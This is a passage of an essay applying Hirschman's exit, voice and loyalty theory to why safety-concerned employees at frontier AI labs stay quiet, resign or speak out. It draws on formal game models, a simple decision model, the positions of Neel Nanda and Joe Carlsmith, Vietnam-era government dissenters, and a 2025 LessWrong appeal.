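# Exit, voice and loyalty: why safety-minded staff at AI companies stay quiet in public

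## Hirschman's theory and the staff it is applied to

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman published *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a book about what people do when a firm, an organization or a state they depend on gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things by complaint, argument or protest, which he called voice. Loyalty, an attachment that makes a member slower to leave, affects which of the two the member chooses. Social scientists have since applied the scheme to emigration, schools, political parties, workplaces and marriage.

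Hirschman's theory also fits a group of people whose jobs did not exist in 1970. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their employees think that advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe, which at worst could kill everyone. These safety-minded staff often work in safety teams, where they test models for dangerous abilities or look for ways to keep them under human control, but others work in engineering, security and policy. Job titles don't reliably show who holds this view, because a member of a safety team may think the risk is small and someone who trains models may think it is large.

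Suppose one of them comes to believe her lab is releasing models faster than it can test them. She can argue the point with colleagues and managers, say it in public while she still works there, or resign and give her reasons. People who share her worry disagree about which she should do, and much of their disagreement depends on facts about labs that outsiders find hard to observe.

Outsiders have a stake in her choice because they know so little without her. A legislator who drafts rules for AI can read a lab's own safety report and can hire an academic to criticize it. Neither of them can easily find out how many days the testers had, which warnings a manager overruled, or whether the people who ran the tests agree with the summary that the company printed. Staff know some of this. They also have money and careers riding on the company, so a criticism from one of them is more telling than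 the same criticism from a rival or a campaigner. (It is not infallible. Employees hold grudges, and a person in one team may see only a small corner of the company.)

Outsiders can easily misread staff's public silence. In research on workplaces, silence means withholding a concern, so an employee who has no concern is not silent in that sense, though outsiders can't tell the difference. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) raises the same difficulty about citizens and governments. Citizens who keep quiet may be content, or they may be unhappy and expect that speaking would achieve nothing. Legislators and campaigners who hear no complaint from inside a lab should therefore hesitate to conclude either that the staff approve or that they are afraid.

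### Exit, voice and the Nigerian railways

Helper, who applied Hirschman's theory to firms and their suppliers, recounts that it began with the declining service of the Nigerian state railway. The railway stayed bad even though it was losing business to trucks, including bulky goods that travelled long distances, such as peanuts, where trains should have had the advantage. This was puzzling because competition is supposed to make a bad supplier improve.

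Hirschman's explanation has two parts. First, when the service got worse, the shippers who minded most switched to trucks. The railway lost revenue, but because the state backed it, the loss did not alarm its managers as it would have alarmed the owners of a private firm. Second, the shippers who left were the ones most likely to complain, because they had the most to lose from late or damaged freight. Without trucks, they would have had to stay, and they would have written letters and pestered the ministers. Those who remained cared less or lacked the means to complain.

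Hirschman saw the same pattern in public schools. The parents who care most about teaching, and who could say exactly what had gone wrong with it, are the first to move their children to private schools. The public school then loses its best critics without losing much money.

This could happen at a lab. If the most worried researchers resign first, those who remain are less worried on average, and fewer people argue for caution in the next dispute over a release date. It is less clear whether managers mind the loss. A lab that thinks safety research slows its products may be content to lose the people who do it. But labs also compete for scarce researchers, and a departure can damage recruitment and morale, which makes a lab more exposed than a railway backed by the treasury. The railway case shows what can happen when exit is easy and does management no harm, but it does not establish that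 labs are in that position.

The possibility of exit gives voice some of its force, so Hirschman did not conclude that people should be prevented from leaving. When an employee who could leave complains, the implied threat gives a manager who would be sorry to lose her a reason to listen, whereas he could safely ignore her if she had nowhere to go. Yet if leaving is very easy, few people will bother with the slow and uncertain work of changing the organization. Hirschman's book mostly stresses this second effect, as though more exit always meant less voice. He later accepted that the relation was more complicated, partly because of East Germany, where a wave of departures in 1989 set off protest among those who stayed.

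An exit also shows management that something is wrong but seldom what it is, whereas voice can include the reason. Hirschman (2008) restates the theory in a dictionary entry, *Exit and voice*. He defines exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and adds that a person can do both. A researcher who resigns and publicly gives the disagreement as her reason has made a noisy exit. One who resigns to spend more time with her family, or who gives no reason, has made a silent exit, and outsiders learn very little from it.

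In Hirschman's theory, loyalty delays exit, because a member who feels attached to an organization puts up with its decline for longer than one who weighs her options coldly. It can also push her towards voice, since she is still there and still cares, especially if she thinks that she has some influence and that the problems can be fixed. Hirschman thought this was useful because holding back the most demanding members for a while gives the organization a chance to recover before its best critics leave. But the loyal member must still be able to leave eventually, since one who will stay whatever happens can't credibly threaten to go. Hirschman knew that attachment could also keep people quiet, and he had in mind the officials who disliked the Vietnam War but stayed in the American government.

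### What loyalty means, and a formal answer

That last possibility points to the weakest part of the theory. Loyalty can explain why a member stays and protests, but also why she stays and says nothing. If she leaves, presumably she was not loyal enough. Barry (1974) made this complaint early, in *Review Article*, a long critique of the book's internal logic. He called loyalty an "ad hoc equation-filler", a phrase Schoppa quotes in *Taking Voice Seriously*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary.

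Barry's second objection is more useful for thinking about labs. Hirschman wrote as if a discontented member faced one choice, between exit and voice. Barry said she faces two choices, whether to leave or stay and whether to speak or keep quiet. She can therefore stay and speak, stay in silence, leave and speak, or leave in silence. Staying in silence has little place in Hirschman's scheme, but it is the outcome that most needs explaining here.

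Dowding, John, Mergoupis and colleagues (2000), in *Exit, voice and loyalty*, reviewed three decades of work on Hirschman's theory and found the results "somewhat disappointing" for such a perceptive idea. They blamed its apparent simplicity. There are several kinds of exit, several kinds of voice and several possible sources of loyalty, and a researcher who doesn't distinguish them cannot derive a testable prediction.

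Formal models are another way to reduce the vagueness, because a modeller has to specify who moves when and who gets what. Gehlbach (2006) built the first in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*. Exit and voice are both costly in this model, and leaders can prevent exit by choosing a policy that members prefer. Voice is the capacity to take part in setting that policy, which gives members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. Gehlbach kept Hirschman's view of loyalty as a psychological trait that inclines people to voice.

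Clark and colleagues model loyalty as an act instead of a trait. A person is loyal when she accepts the change and carries on as before, without protest. People in the model do this when they can do no better, not out of affection or hope. Barry's silent staying is effectively the same act. For lab staff, it is clearer to call this act silence and keep the word loyalty for attachment to the company.

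The model is a game between a government and a citizen, but it translates readily into a lab and a researcher. The government has taken from the citizen a benefit worth 1. At a lab the benefit might be a promise, since dropped, to test every new model for three months before release. The researcher moves first, and the payoffs are these:

- If she leaves, she gets E, the value to her of leaving as compared with staying quietly. The lab keeps the 1 that it gained by dropping the promise.
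- If she stays and says nothing, she gets 0. The lab keeps the 1 and also has L, the value it puts on keeping her.
- If she speaks, she pays a cost c whatever happens next. The lab may restore the promise, in which case she has 1 − c and the lab has L. Or it may ignore her. Then she either leaves, with E − c for her and 1 for the lab, or stays, with −c for her and 1 + L for the lab.

The game can be solved backwards, starting with the researcher's choice after the lab has ignored her. She will leave only if E is above 0. If E is 0 or less, the lab knows that she will stay whatever it does, so it ignores her and gets 1 + L instead of the L it would get by giving way. If E is above 0, the lab would keep 1 but lose L by ignoring her. It therefore gives way only if L is greater than 1, that is, if it values her more than it values the broken promise. The researcher can foresee this, so she speaks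 only if she has a believable threat to leave (E above 0), the lab depends on her (L above 1), and winning the argument is worth at least as much to her as leaving without speaking (E no greater than 1 − c).

Some invented numbers show how narrow the conditions for speaking can be. Suppose L is 2 and the cost of speaking, c, is 0.3. A researcher whose E is −0.2 stays and keeps quiet. One whose E is 0.5 speaks, because she expects to win and end up with 0.7. One whose E is 0.9 leaves quietly, because even winning would give her less. If c rises to 0.8, the researcher with an E of 0.5 also leaves quietly, because winning would give her only 0.2. These figures illustrate Hirschman's two claims about exit, that voice is powerless without a way out and that nobody bothers to use it when the way out is very good.

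So the model resolves the vagueness Barry complained about, but it leaves out most of what Hirschman meant by loyalty. It is also more useful for drawing inferences than for describing anyone's motives. Three of its lessons apply to AI labs.

A researcher's departure does not show that the lab's managers would have ignored her concerns. She may have left because she knew they would, or because she had a very good offer elsewhere and speaking up would have been unpleasant, even though managers would have given way if she had asked.

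The absence of open conflict does not show that staff are weak. In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take the citizen's benefit. If it depends on her and she can leave, it foresees trouble and leaves the benefit alone, so she has no need to speak up. A senior researcher whom the lab badly wants to keep might be quiet for this reason, while a junior colleague is quiet because she has no leverage.

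People can also misjudge their position. In the simple game, everyone knows everyone's payoffs, so nobody speaks in vain. Clark and colleagues note that a citizen who is unsure how much the government needs her may speak, find out that it doesn't, and end up worse off than if she had stayed quiet.

Schoppa thinks the model gives far too much weight to exit. Its conclusion, that voice works only when the speaker can leave, depends on assuming that both sides know everything and that whatever one gains the other loses. If leaders don't know everything, voice can work by telling them something new, and if both sides can gain, leaders may be glad to hear it. Schoppa also objects that the model assumes a group has already solved the problem of organizing. People who cannot escape a bad policy individually have the strongest reason to band together, and once enough of them expect the others to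 join, protest can grow very fast. On this account, influence is high when leaving is very easy or nearly impossible. It is lowest somewhere in the middle, where people are too tied down to threaten to leave but not trapped enough to organize.

Whether Hirschman or Clark and colleagues are right depends on the kind of dispute, and labs have both kinds. Hirschman imagined decline as an accident that managers would want to repair if they heard about it. If a safety test has a flaw that nobody senior has noticed, for example, the researcher who reports it needs no threat. Clark and colleagues imagine a deliberate choice. If executives picked a release date knowing the testers' objections, repeating those objections will probably add nothing unless a threat backs them. Schoppa's point about numbers still applies, because forty researchers who object together have leverage that none of them has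 alone.

But a safety-minded researcher's aims don't quite match those of the shipper, who wants his peanuts delivered, or the citizen, who wants her benefit back. The researcher is mainly worried about harm to other people, and about a danger that would reach her wherever she worked, the sort of thing Hirschman called a public evil. So she also has to weigh the good she could do by each route.

### Internal voice, public voice and four kinds of public speech

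In the passage that Helper quotes, Hirschman defined voice broadly as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from," a bad state of affairs. He included petitions to management, appeals over management's head and efforts to stir up public opinion. Grouping these together works for a railway's customers because the stationmaster cannot dismiss them for complaining, whether to him or to a newspaper.

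An employee is in a different position, because the people she criticizes control her work, her pay and her access to information, so it matters a great deal who hears her. Internal voice reaches only colleagues and managers, through channels such as a comment on a draft safety report, a question at a staff meeting or a blunt memo to the chief executive. Public voice reaches outsiders such as the press, legislators or the public. Internal voice lets managers change course without embarrassment, and it can draw on confidential facts, since the listeners already know them. But managers who do not want to change course can shelve it without anyone outside knowing. Public voice brings in people with power over the company, but it may also end the trust that made people inside the company listen to her.

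The line between internal and public voice is slightly blurred. A memo meant for managers may end up in a newspaper, where it works as public voice whatever its writer intended. Most cases are clear enough, though, and Dowding and colleagues asked for just this sort of separation. A researcher who never speaks to journalists may be the most outspoken person in every meeting, so it would be a mistake to call her silent without saying where.

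Public speech also includes different kinds of act, and people who urge lab staff to speak out often have quite different ones in mind from people who warn them against it. A researcher worried about rushed testing, for example, could say any of four things in public.

She could say in general terms that advanced AI might kill a great many people and that the world is not ready for it. Chief executives of frontier labs have said similar things, so she risks little by repeating it, and outsiders learn little about her company. They do learn that one more person with technical knowledge takes the danger seriously, which has some value when a legislator suspects that the idea is marketing.

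A safety-minded employee could state a stronger policy view than her company's. For example, she might say that the law should require an independent test before any release, while her company prefers voluntary commitments. She would reveal no secret and accuse nobody, but she would be telling legislators that the company's lobbyists do not speak for all its staff. Her managers may find that more annoying than talk about extinction.

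An employee could criticize her employer's decisions, for instance by saying that the company released its last model too soon. She would then be using her standing as an insider against the people who employ her. If the facts behind her judgment are confidential, she cannot disclose them, and outsiders must decide how much to trust her judgment.

Or she could disclose non-public facts, such as that the testers asked for six weeks and got six days. This gives outsiders something they can check and act on. It is also the kind of speech most likely to break a contract, and some disclosures could themselves do harm, for example by describing a security weakness that an attacker could use.

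The order runs roughly from safest to most dangerous for the speaker, and from least to most informative for the listener. But a detailed argument for a particular law may do more good than disclosing a minor fact, at a fraction of the risk. Advice to speak publicly is therefore incomplete until the adviser says which kind of speech is meant, and evidence that staff freely discuss AI risk in general does not show whether they would criticize a decision by their own company.

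### A simple decision model

A little arithmetic helps to show where the people who give this advice part company. Leave the researcher's own interests aside for the moment, and count only the good that she does for the world. Five quantities matter:

- I is the good she does through quiet influence inside the lab.
- d is the share of that influence she would lose by speaking publicly.
- P is the value of a public statement from a current employee.
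- Q is the value of a public statement from someone who has left.
- W is the value of the work she would do elsewhere.

If she stays and keeps quiet in public, the value of her choice is I. If she speaks and stays, she keeps what remains of her influence and adds the value of the statement, for a total of (1 − d)I + P. If she leaves and says why, the total is Q + W. So speaking while employed is better than staying silent when P is greater than dI, and noisy exit is better than staying silent when Q + W is greater than I.

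The numbers in the table are invented, and only their relative size matters. P is 2, Q is 4 and W is 5 throughout.

| Invented case | Stay silent in public | Speak and stay | Leave and say why | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 10, d = 0.3 | 10 | 9 | 9 | Silence |
| I = 10, d = 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 9 | Speaking |
| I = 8, d = 0.3 | 8 | 7.6 | 9 | Leaving |

In the first case, she would lose 3 units of influence by speaking and gain only 2. In the second, managers are more tolerant, the loss shrinks to 1, and she should speak. In the third, managers are as intolerant as in the first, but she has less influence to protect and would do more good outside the company. The differences between the cases are small. Two researchers with the same values and the same fears about AI could reach opposite decisions because one thinks she would lose a tenth of her influence by making a public statement and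 the other thinks she would lose nearly a third.

People who want safety-minded staff to stay and argue inside the company tend to believe that I is large and that public criticism would destroy much of it. Those who want staff to speak publicly while employed think that d is smaller than staff fear, or that P is larger than staff think. Those who favour leaving doubt that I is large.

I is the difference her presence makes compared with what would happen without her. If her replacement would have made the same arguments, I is small, however busy she is. I could even be negative if her own work speeds up the technology she fears, or if her presence gives outsiders unwarranted reassurance. d has to include the chance of dismissal. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the lab fires her and she loses all her influence, and otherwise she loses a tenth of it, then d is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19.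 With I at 10 and P at 2, speaking is still slightly better, because the expected loss of influence is 1.9. Each of the four kinds of public speech has its own P and its own d, so she may have good reason to argue for a law and equally good reason not to criticize last month's release.

Seniority raises both I and P. A researcher with a large I has more to lose by speaking, but journalists and legislators also pay more attention to her, so the most influential people need not be the quietest. If P grows in proportion to I, her rank doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on the ratio of P to I and the size of d.

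The five quantities also affect one another. Hirschman's point about exit applies here, since part of I may come from the managers' knowledge that she could leave and explain why in public. If so, anything that lowers Q also lowers I. A non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids her to criticize the company even with true or public facts, would weaken her statement after she left and could also weaken her arguments while she stayed. The quantities also depend on what her colleagues do. If thirty of them sign the same letter, P goes up and d probably comes down, since a lab can hardly shut thirty researchers out of its meetings. A researcher who does the calculation as though she were acting alone may conclude that she should stay quiet, when the group, doing it together, would not.

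We can now bring her own interests back in. K is her personal loss from speaking while employed, such as a missed promotion, a lawsuit, or colleagues who stop having lunch with her. X is her personal loss from leaving noisily, which includes pay, friends and any unvested shares. Both must be in the same units as the other terms, so their size depends on how much weight she gives to her own welfare against the good of others. She now speaks rather than stays silent only if P − dI is greater than K, and she makes a noisy exit rather than stays silent only if Q + W − I is greater than X. In the second row of the table, the advantage of speaking over silence was 1, so any K above 1 outweighs it. A modest personal loss is enough to keep her quiet because, on these numbers, speaking was only slightly better for the public than silence.

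The same reasoning helps explain silent exits. A leaver who says nothing does W, while one who speaks does Q + W. Leaving aside any personal harm, she ought to speak whenever her statement would do some good and would not spoil her later work. So when someone with a serious concern resigns and keeps it to herself, she either doubts that anyone would benefit from hearing it or expects to suffer for saying it.

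Silent staying has the same two possible explanations. One researcher keeps quiet because she has concluded that she does more good this way (dI exceeds P). Another wants to speak and thinks it would help, but keeps quiet because of K. Better legal protection or a change in how the company pays people might free the second researcher to speak, but would not change the first one's mind. Both behave the same way in public, so observers could tell them apart only by finding out what each would say if her job and money were safe.

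## The case for staying and arguing inside

Someone who believes that her employer may help to cause a catastrophe still has a reason to hesitate before resigning, which Hirschman gave in the seventh chapter of his book, on loyalty. A customer who gives up on a bad brand of toaster has no further dealings with it, but some organizations produce things that affect people whether they belong or not. Economists call these public goods when people want them, and Hirschman called them public evils when people don't. An official who resigns over her government's foreign policy still has to live through the wars it starts. Even parents who move a child to a private school still live among people who were taught at the public school.

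In such cases, Hirschman argued, full exit is impossible. A member who leaves stops helping to produce the harm but still suffers from it. She will still care what the organization does, so her real choice is whether to fight it from inside or outside. If her departure would make the organization worse, she also has a reason to stay that the toaster's owner doesn't have. An AI catastrophe fits this pattern very closely, because employees who had quit would be harmed too.

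Hirschman also noticed that if an organization grows steadily more dangerous, a member who stays to prevent the worst will find it harder to leave each year, because each year there is something worse to prevent. He thought people mostly used this argument for staying to excuse opportunism, but he conceded that it could be right for great powers. When a great power's government is on a dangerous course, the rest of the world may be better off if some of the government's more sensible officials are too timid to resign, because they will still be there when the crisis comes.

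The argument has a gap, because a greater danger is not in itself a reason to stay. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. If a researcher stays, she lowers its probability by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 units. If she leaves and speaks out, she lowers it by 0.02 points, which is worth 0.2. If the catastrophe would be ten times as bad, those values rise to 1 and 2, and leaving is still twice as good. The greater danger favours staying only if it also gives her more influence inside, perhaps because her managers become frightened and start to listen. Whichever route is better, it makes her salary and friendships count for less in the comparison.

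### Neel Nanda's argument

Neel Nanda leads an AI safety team at Google DeepMind. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, credits him with dozens of influential papers and with mentoring 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. His influence inside a lab might therefore be worth protecting. In September 2025 a public appeal urged safety-minded staff to say openly that they would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) to the current race to build it. Nanda declined and publicly explained why.

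Part of his answer was that he disagrees with the appeal. A ban might be nice in theory, but he thinks it has almost no political prospects and that governments would probably implement it badly. He also doesn't think making advanced AI safe is so hard that every plan short of a ban is doomed. If he campaigned for a policy, he would pick one more likely to happen.

The rest of his answer would apply even to someone who did favour a ban. He argued that a public statement from a lab researcher may well go unnoticed and so do nothing. If people do notice it, some of them will be colleagues and managers who resent the trouble it may cause the company, and the researcher will lose influence. In the simple decision model, the value of the statement (P) is therefore close to zero whenever the share of influence she loses (d) is small. This isn't quite a proof, since a statement can reach people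 outside the company without attracting much notice inside it. A legislator's adviser, for example, might read a list of signatures that hardly anyone at the company looks at.

But Nanda doubts that P would be large even if the right people were paying attention. Prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, already give such warnings, and Nanda would be shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees joined a call for everything to stop. Many safety staff sincerely disagree with such calls. Even if half of them signed, legislators would see a divided profession, roughly as they do now.

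He worries that speaking out publicly would lead senior people to see safety researchers in general as radical troublemakers and listen less to all of them. He thinks this has already happened to some degree, after several waves of safety departures from OpenAI and the brief removal of its chief executive in 2023, which many people took for an attempted coup. He isn't much afraid that a lab would fire someone for speaking out, because that would be foolish and would create a martyr.

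The decision model counted only the speaker's own loss of influence, and this last point adds her colleagues' losses. Suppose she has 30 safety-minded colleagues, each of whom does 10 units of good through quiet influence, and her statement reduces that by 1 per cent. Together they lose 3 units, more than the 2 units her statement was worth in the earlier table, so she could do more harm than good even if she lost no influence herself. Her statement could also help her colleagues by making it safer for them to speak, and Nanda's argument doesn't rule that out. The effect depends on how managers react to the first person who speaks.

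Nanda pointed out that most safety researchers have no public following, and that the colleagues who build the models don't keep track of which researchers have said what in public. Those colleagues do read the company's internal channels, so someone who wants to change their minds could write a memo and circulate it widely, or post the most convincing examples of current models behaving alarmingly. Nanda expects this to be very hard, and risky for the cause if done badly, though easier as AI gets scarier. It was not among his own priorities. He argues for being inside more because people can do safety research and influence particular decisions there than because they might persuade Google DeepMind that the whole industry should stop.

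The case for staying depends on seeing large companies as bureaucracies whose parts disagree. Nanda and Nate Soares, who wants a global halt, argued at length about how much a company's control over media appearances reveals about the rest of it. The people who decide how to train a model, the security staff, the policy team and the executives who set a release date have different aims and different amounts of patience, and an insider can learn which of them will listen. Nanda's colleague Rohin Shah also described the work this way to Wiblin, saying his team's bottleneck had moved from working out the ideal approach to getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organization. An outsider who publishes the ideal approach still can't sit down with the engineer whose code has to change.

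Someone in the same debate told Nanda that his worry about senior managers was itself a reason to expect little from working inside his lab. If managers would stop listening to safety staff over one public sentence, the critic argued, they couldn't have been listening much before. Nanda replied that decision-makers behave this way at any organization that cares about its image. They would prefer staff not to improvise in public, even if the company itself wanted to raise the alarm. He may be right, but if managers object only to publicity, an employee can be blunt in private without losing influence. If they object to hearing that the company is wrong, she will lose her influence the first time she tells them so, even if she has kept quiet in public.

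Nanda also warned against reading silence as corruption. People who think a ban is the most important goal have little reason to work at a lab, he said, while people who put more hope in gradual improvements have good reason not to annoy the colleagues they hope to influence. Honest disagreement would therefore keep staff quiet even without greed or fear. This is a fair point, but it leaves out people who would welcome a halt, don't expect one, and try to make things less bad from within.

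### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is one of them. He spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where he wrote about whether advanced AI might seek power for itself. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out the character and values its model, Claude, is supposed to have. In a long published account of his reasons, he said the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company try.

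He went anyway, partly because of the job itself. He thought that it suited his background, that few people had ever attempted anything like it, and that it would matter more as AI systems gained influence. He gave some weight to the objection that the main danger comes from systems that disobey such a document, so improving the document would do little to reduce that danger. He also wanted to see how frontier development really works, after years of writing about it from a distance, and to work beside the people most likely to put any safety plan into practice.

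Carlsmith then asked whether anyone should work at such a company. As a first approximation, an extra employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, good or bad. He guessed that Anthropic does more good than harm, though with less confidence than he would like. A frontier lab can study the most capable models and publish what it finds, show other companies what careful practice looks like, and use its technical authority to support regulation or a warning. He weighed these benefits against its part in speeding up the race. But he did not think the balance of good and harm settled whether he should work there, because someone at a harmful institution can still push it in a better direction. He also knew people at companies he thought worse than Anthropic who seemed to him right to be there.

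He was wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business. This seriously limited what he expected from inside influence. He thought it might improve the many decisions where safety costs the company little, but he was much less sure about the few where safety would ruin the business. He thought a time might come when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race unilaterally, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

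Carlsmith's case, unlike Nanda's, shows that a person can work inside a lab without hiding a drastic view of it. He settled in advance what he could publish without approval, and he wrote the essay partly to stop people from reading his move as an endorsement. He also accepted equity, after considering how it might affect his judgment. But his position was unusually strong. He already had a reputation as a writer, and he bargained before he joined, when the company wanted something from him and he could still easily refuse. A junior engineer who comes to the same opinions in her second year can't easily renegotiate her terms.

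### The officials who doubted the Vietnam War

The best-known objection to staying comes from a government insider during the Vietnam War. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) asked what had happened to the people in Washington who doubted the war. He had been one of them, as an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. He wrote that the government had driven out many of its real experts, but that doubters remained, and the president listened to some of them. They changed very little, for two reasons that people often confuse.

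Thomson called one reason officials kept quiet the "effectiveness" trap. In Washington, effectiveness meant a blend of training, style and connections, and an official could lose it by fighting the wrong battle. It was damning to have colleagues whisper, "I'm afraid Charlie's beginning to lose his effectiveness." So officials gave way on one question in order to be effective on later ones. Ambition doesn't fully explain their silence, because rich and famous men with a secure place in history also kept quiet for fear of losing their connection with power. Officials were reluctant to resign for the same reason. They thought that by staying they might prevent a few bad things and perhaps bring about a few good ones, and that they would lose that chance if they left.

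The other reason, which Thomson called the domestication of dissenters, applied to people who did speak. When George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate. As the war escalated, they periodically invited him to put his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had given the opposing view a fair hearing, and nobody had to be unpleasant. When Bill Moyers, an aide who had doubts about the bombing, came into a meeting, President Johnson is said to have greeted him fondly as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being his own superior's "favorite dove."

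Hirschman took up Thomson's account two years later and explained why the role weakens a dissenter. Once the role is recognized, his colleagues know what he will say and can discount it in advance. If a reviewer at a lab has objected to all ten previous releases, managers learn nothing from her objection to the eleventh. They might pay attention if she had objected to only two. This is unfair to Ball, because a man who opposes every step of a disastrous policy may be right every time. He is even easier to ignore if everyone knows he will never resign, since his colleagues then have neither new information nor a threat to consider.

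Thomson had also noticed that the White House used its doubters to calm the war's critics, which they did well because they shared some of the criticism. One brilliant colleague, who had worked on Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his working days on public relations, answering letters and meeting delegations of Quakers, academics and housewives. His orders were to keep such people away from the busy officials who made the policy, most of whom had no doubts. Thomson wrote a government pamphlet called *Why Vietnam* and fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

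An AI company could reassure a worried legislator, or a talented applicant with ethical concerns, by having a researcher who is visibly worried about catastrophe talk to them. Even if she tells them only the truth, she may leave them with the impression that people like her are in charge.

Hope helped to keep the doubters in their posts, because they would lose little by waiting if the policy was about to collapse by itself. In January 1965 Thomson told one of the highest officials in the administration that he was afraid of the plan for air strikes. The official told him not to worry, because a neutral government would soon take power in Saigon and politely ask the Americans to leave. After the bombing began, Thomson and others told themselves that there would be a peace conference within six months, since things couldn't go on as they were.

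### How far the comparison holds

Thomson himself allowed that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left before the autumn of 1966. Ball's failure to stop the war doesn't show that he achieved nothing, because nobody can know how it would have gone without him. Successful dissent is also harder to notice. People write books about the disasters that insiders failed to prevent, but an official who talks a president out of a war probably leaves little record beyond a memorandum.

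A second reply is that lab researchers don't only give advice. Ball could affect the war only by persuading people. A safety researcher can build a monitor that catches a model misbehaving, or a better test for dangerous abilities, and these work whether or not the chief executive shares her fears. This seems to me the most important difference between the two cases, and it fits what Nanda and Shah describe. But the objection still has some force, because the same work can make a product easier to sell or a risky release look respectable. The researcher has no control over that unless she also has a say in the larger decisions, and there, like Ball, she can only try to persuade people.

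Thomson suggested that officials in Washington were slow to resign in protest because they had nowhere to go, whereas a British minister who resigns still has a seat in Parliament from which to attack the policy. A researcher who leaves an AI lab, by contrast, can keep working on the same problem at a rival, a university, a non-profit group or a government institute. By Hirschman's reasoning about exit, that ought to strengthen her voice while she stays. But it also means she can't justify staying by saying that leaving would mean giving up all influence.

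Carlsmith's example suggests another reply, at least to the worry about public relations. The company would have trouble using him to reassure a legislator who had read his essay. The doubters in the White House could be used to reassure people because they kept the full extent of their disagreement private. A lab employee whose views are on record is harder to use this way, but this reply doesn't help someone who accepts Nanda's reasons for not making their views public.

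### Influence in use and influence in reserve

Holding back can still make sense. People who object to everything tire their listeners, and some warnings do more good later. One participant in the 2025 debate had signed a 2023 public letter calling for a pause in AI development but now thought that call premature. The participant expected clearer evidence of danger within a few years and did not want to use up the political will for a pause before then. Carlsmith similarly thinks Anthropic should be careful how it uses its credibility when it warns of danger.

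Waiting to object can always look better than objecting now. Suppose an objection would do 10 units of good today. The stakes rise by 30 per cent a year, and each year there is a one-in-five chance that the researcher loses her job, her standing or her willingness to speak up. Waiting a year is then worth 10 × 1.3 × 0.8, or 10.4, so she waits. The next year she faces the same proportions and waits again. Her arithmetic is correct every time, but she may never object. After ten years, there is only about a one-in-nine chance that she still could. Hirschman's point about worsening evils applies here to speaking up inside the company as well as to leaving it.

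A researcher who keeps quiet to preserve her influence can avoid waiting indefinitely by choosing a particular decision to save it for. For example, she might say nothing about this month's release because the company will decide in March whether to let its models run experiments unsupervised. If March passes and she finds another reason to wait, that suggests she will keep putting off speaking up. It would help to write down the decision and its date beforehand and give the note to a friend outside the company who will remember it. Carlsmith did something similar in public when he wrote that he would take it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from the sort of writing he wanted to do.

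It is hard to write good conditions for the decisions that matter most. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, was once asked how capable a model would have to be before he halted development. Speaking only for himself, he said that capability alone would not decide it. He would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what stopping would achieve, and whether the world would respond with serious regulation or laugh and carry on. That is sensible, and a fixed threshold might well be worse, but a person who wants to continue can nearly always conclude that stopping would achieve nothing.

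Her past behaviour is better evidence than her intentions. Has she ever opposed something that her managers badly wanted, and did anything change that cost the company money or time? Improvements that also help the product don't count for much, since the company might have made them anyway. It also matters whether managers ask for her opinion while the release date can still move or only after they have settled it. Ball's colleagues seem to have asked for his only after they had settled each new step in the war. If her calendar shows that she spends most of her week explaining the company to worried outsiders, she is doing the job of Thomson's colleague.

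A researcher who saves her influence for later also assumes that using it leaves her with less. Some objections do use up influence, but others don't. If she warns that a test is flawed and turns out to be right, her managers will probably be more willing to listen next time. If she has agreed to everything for three years, she has no such record when she finally objects, and they may reasonably wonder why this release is different.

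## The case for speaking publicly while still employed

The appeal Nanda turned down was *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), which Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau (who posts as Ishual) published on the discussion site LessWrong. They were writing to people who had joined a lab hoping to make it safer, thought the race to build superintelligence could well end in human extinction, and would rather everyone stopped. Without calling for resignations, they asked these people to say openly that a saner world would agree not to build such systems, at least until somebody knows how to do it safely.

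They also asked staff with influence to press their lab to let employees say this without retaliation, and to report it publicly if the lab refused. They wanted everyone else concerned about AI risk to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical about the motives of those who join and keep quiet. A comment under someone else's post or a remark on a podcast would count as speaking out. But a researcher has not spoken out in their sense if her own colleagues can't tell whether she would prefer a ban to the race.

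The second of the four kinds of public speech is expressing a policy view stronger than the employer's. A researcher can do this and still work as hard as before. Bagiński and Buteau compare her to the Americans who supported arms control during the Cold War without wanting their country to disarm alone. Buteau thinks her position is more loyal than ordinary safety advocacy, because she wants every company to accept a limit, whereas the usual advocate asks her own company to accept a burden that its rivals avoid. A friend of his at a lab accepted this argument but still expected to lose face with colleagues.

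### Why private agreement is not enough

Bagiński and Buteau's main argument is about coordination. They compare a halt to a stag hunt, a game from game theory in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who would much prefer the stag will still go after a rabbit unless he expects the others to turn up, and they are wondering the same about him. Even if every hunter privately wants the stag, they also need common knowledge of it, meaning that each knows what the others want, knows that they know what he wants, and so on.

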